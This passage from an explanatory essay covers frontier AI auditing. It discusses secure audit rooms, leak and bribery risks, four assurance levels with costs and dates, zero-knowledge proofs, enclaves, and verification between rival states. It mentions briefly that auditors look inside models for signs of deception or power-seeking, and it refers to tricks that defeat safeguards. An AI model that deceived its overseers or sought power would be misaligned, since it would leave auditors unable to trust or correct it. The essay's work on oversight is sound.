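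Secure rooms cannot stop auditors from remembering what they see. Nobody could memorise billions of weights, but the width that OpenAI wanted to keep secret is a single number, and an auditor could easily remember a training method or a trick that defeats the safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests background checks and dividing the most sensitive information among several auditors. It also points to company mergers, where "clean teams" see a rival's secrets but take no part in decisions that could exploit them.

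Someone could also bribe or threaten an auditor, a guard or a technician. Careful searches make it harder to smuggle out a storage device, but the searchers must be trustworthy too. Tlaie and Farrell include a rogue contractor among the threats to remote evaluations, along with an evaluator who carelessly stores a password where others can find it. Cryptography gives such people less to steal if the weights never leave the owner's computers, but the owner's staff can still copy them.

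Travel slows the work and rules out experts who can't spend weeks away from home. The room also needs a connection to enough GPUs to run the model. Volkov and colleagues suggest building rooms in AI hubs and universities, using existing ones, or setting up temporary ones on demand. That would reduce travel and let more academics study leading models. But a room far from the owner's data centre needs either its own copy of the weights or a network connection to the original, and either gives thieves another target.

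### What the assurance levels require

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit can justify. They recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The dates and costs below are their rough estimates from January 2026. For the level 3 and 4 dates, they assumed that large investments would begin soon.

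| Level | Duration | What auditors get | Ready | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | API access to several versions of a model, including its scores and written reasoning | Already | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Grey-box access, samples of training logs, safety documents and staff interviews | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data and continuous monitoring | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
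| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

Even level 1 includes the scores that reveal a model's last layer, so an owner may need a contract or a query limit from the start. Levels 3 and 4 depend on new technology. Brundage and colleagues see zero-knowledge proofs as promising for "pre-specified data or operations" but want more research to make them efficient enough to use at scale. They also say private evaluations in enclaves need "significant efficiency improvements" before they can work for frontier models.

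Both technologies advanced later that year, with FlashProve and the double-blind test of Gemini. Computing costs now seem a minor obstacle for proofs. Exact FlashProve proofs of a million output tokens would cost an estimated $6,000, or 1% to 2% of the cost of a level 1 audit.

Completeness is a harder problem, because a proof can show that a model with a certain commitment gave a certain answer, but not that the company has no other model. Brundage and colleagues give the examples of a disabled safety feature and of weights carried out of a data centre on a USB stick, both of which are easy to miss and can have serious consequences. To detect such problems, they propose rewards for whistleblowers, records of how a company uses all its computing power, and proofs of training. Auditors would also interview staff and read internal decisions, which no proof about a model can replace.

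Tlaie and Farrell think only some tests need white-box access. An auditor can check for obvious bias through an API, for example, but needs to look inside the model for signs of deception or of a tendency to seek power. For remote white-box audits, they propose several layers of protection. Enclaves would hide the weights, and an interface would allow only certain kinds of query. Added noise would make it harder to infer secrets from results, and slow network connections would make it harder to copy large files. Contracts and training would cover what technology can't, without silencing whistleblowers.

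They thought that homomorphic encryption was far from ready for modern language models and that enclaves were the most promising way to protect the weights. In 2025 they didn't know whether an enclave could handle a model with billions of weights, but Pour Demain's test has since shown that one can.

### Auditors that the owner cannot trust

Volkov and colleagues argue that secure rooms already offer a lot of security for little money, though they leave a detailed cost analysis for later. Their argument is convincing when the owner and the auditor are subject to the same laws. The owner can sue an auditor who leaks secrets, and the auditor's career depends on reputation, so the room only has to prevent accidents and make theft difficult.

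Rival states can't rely on courts or reputations in this way. The host would fear espionage, and visiting inspectors would worry that the host was recording their tests. A mathematical proof avoids much of this, because each country can check it at home with software it wrote itself. This could suggest that rivals will accept only mathematical guarantees.

Brundage and colleagues come close to this view. They designed level 4 partly with an agreement between the United States and China in mind, and describe its results as "treaty-grade". Level 4 relies on cryptographic records and verified software, but also on several independent teams of auditors, surprise inspections, interviews, and taking apart hardware samples to look for tampering. The inspections are necessary because a country could prove everything about its declared models while training another in an undeclared building.
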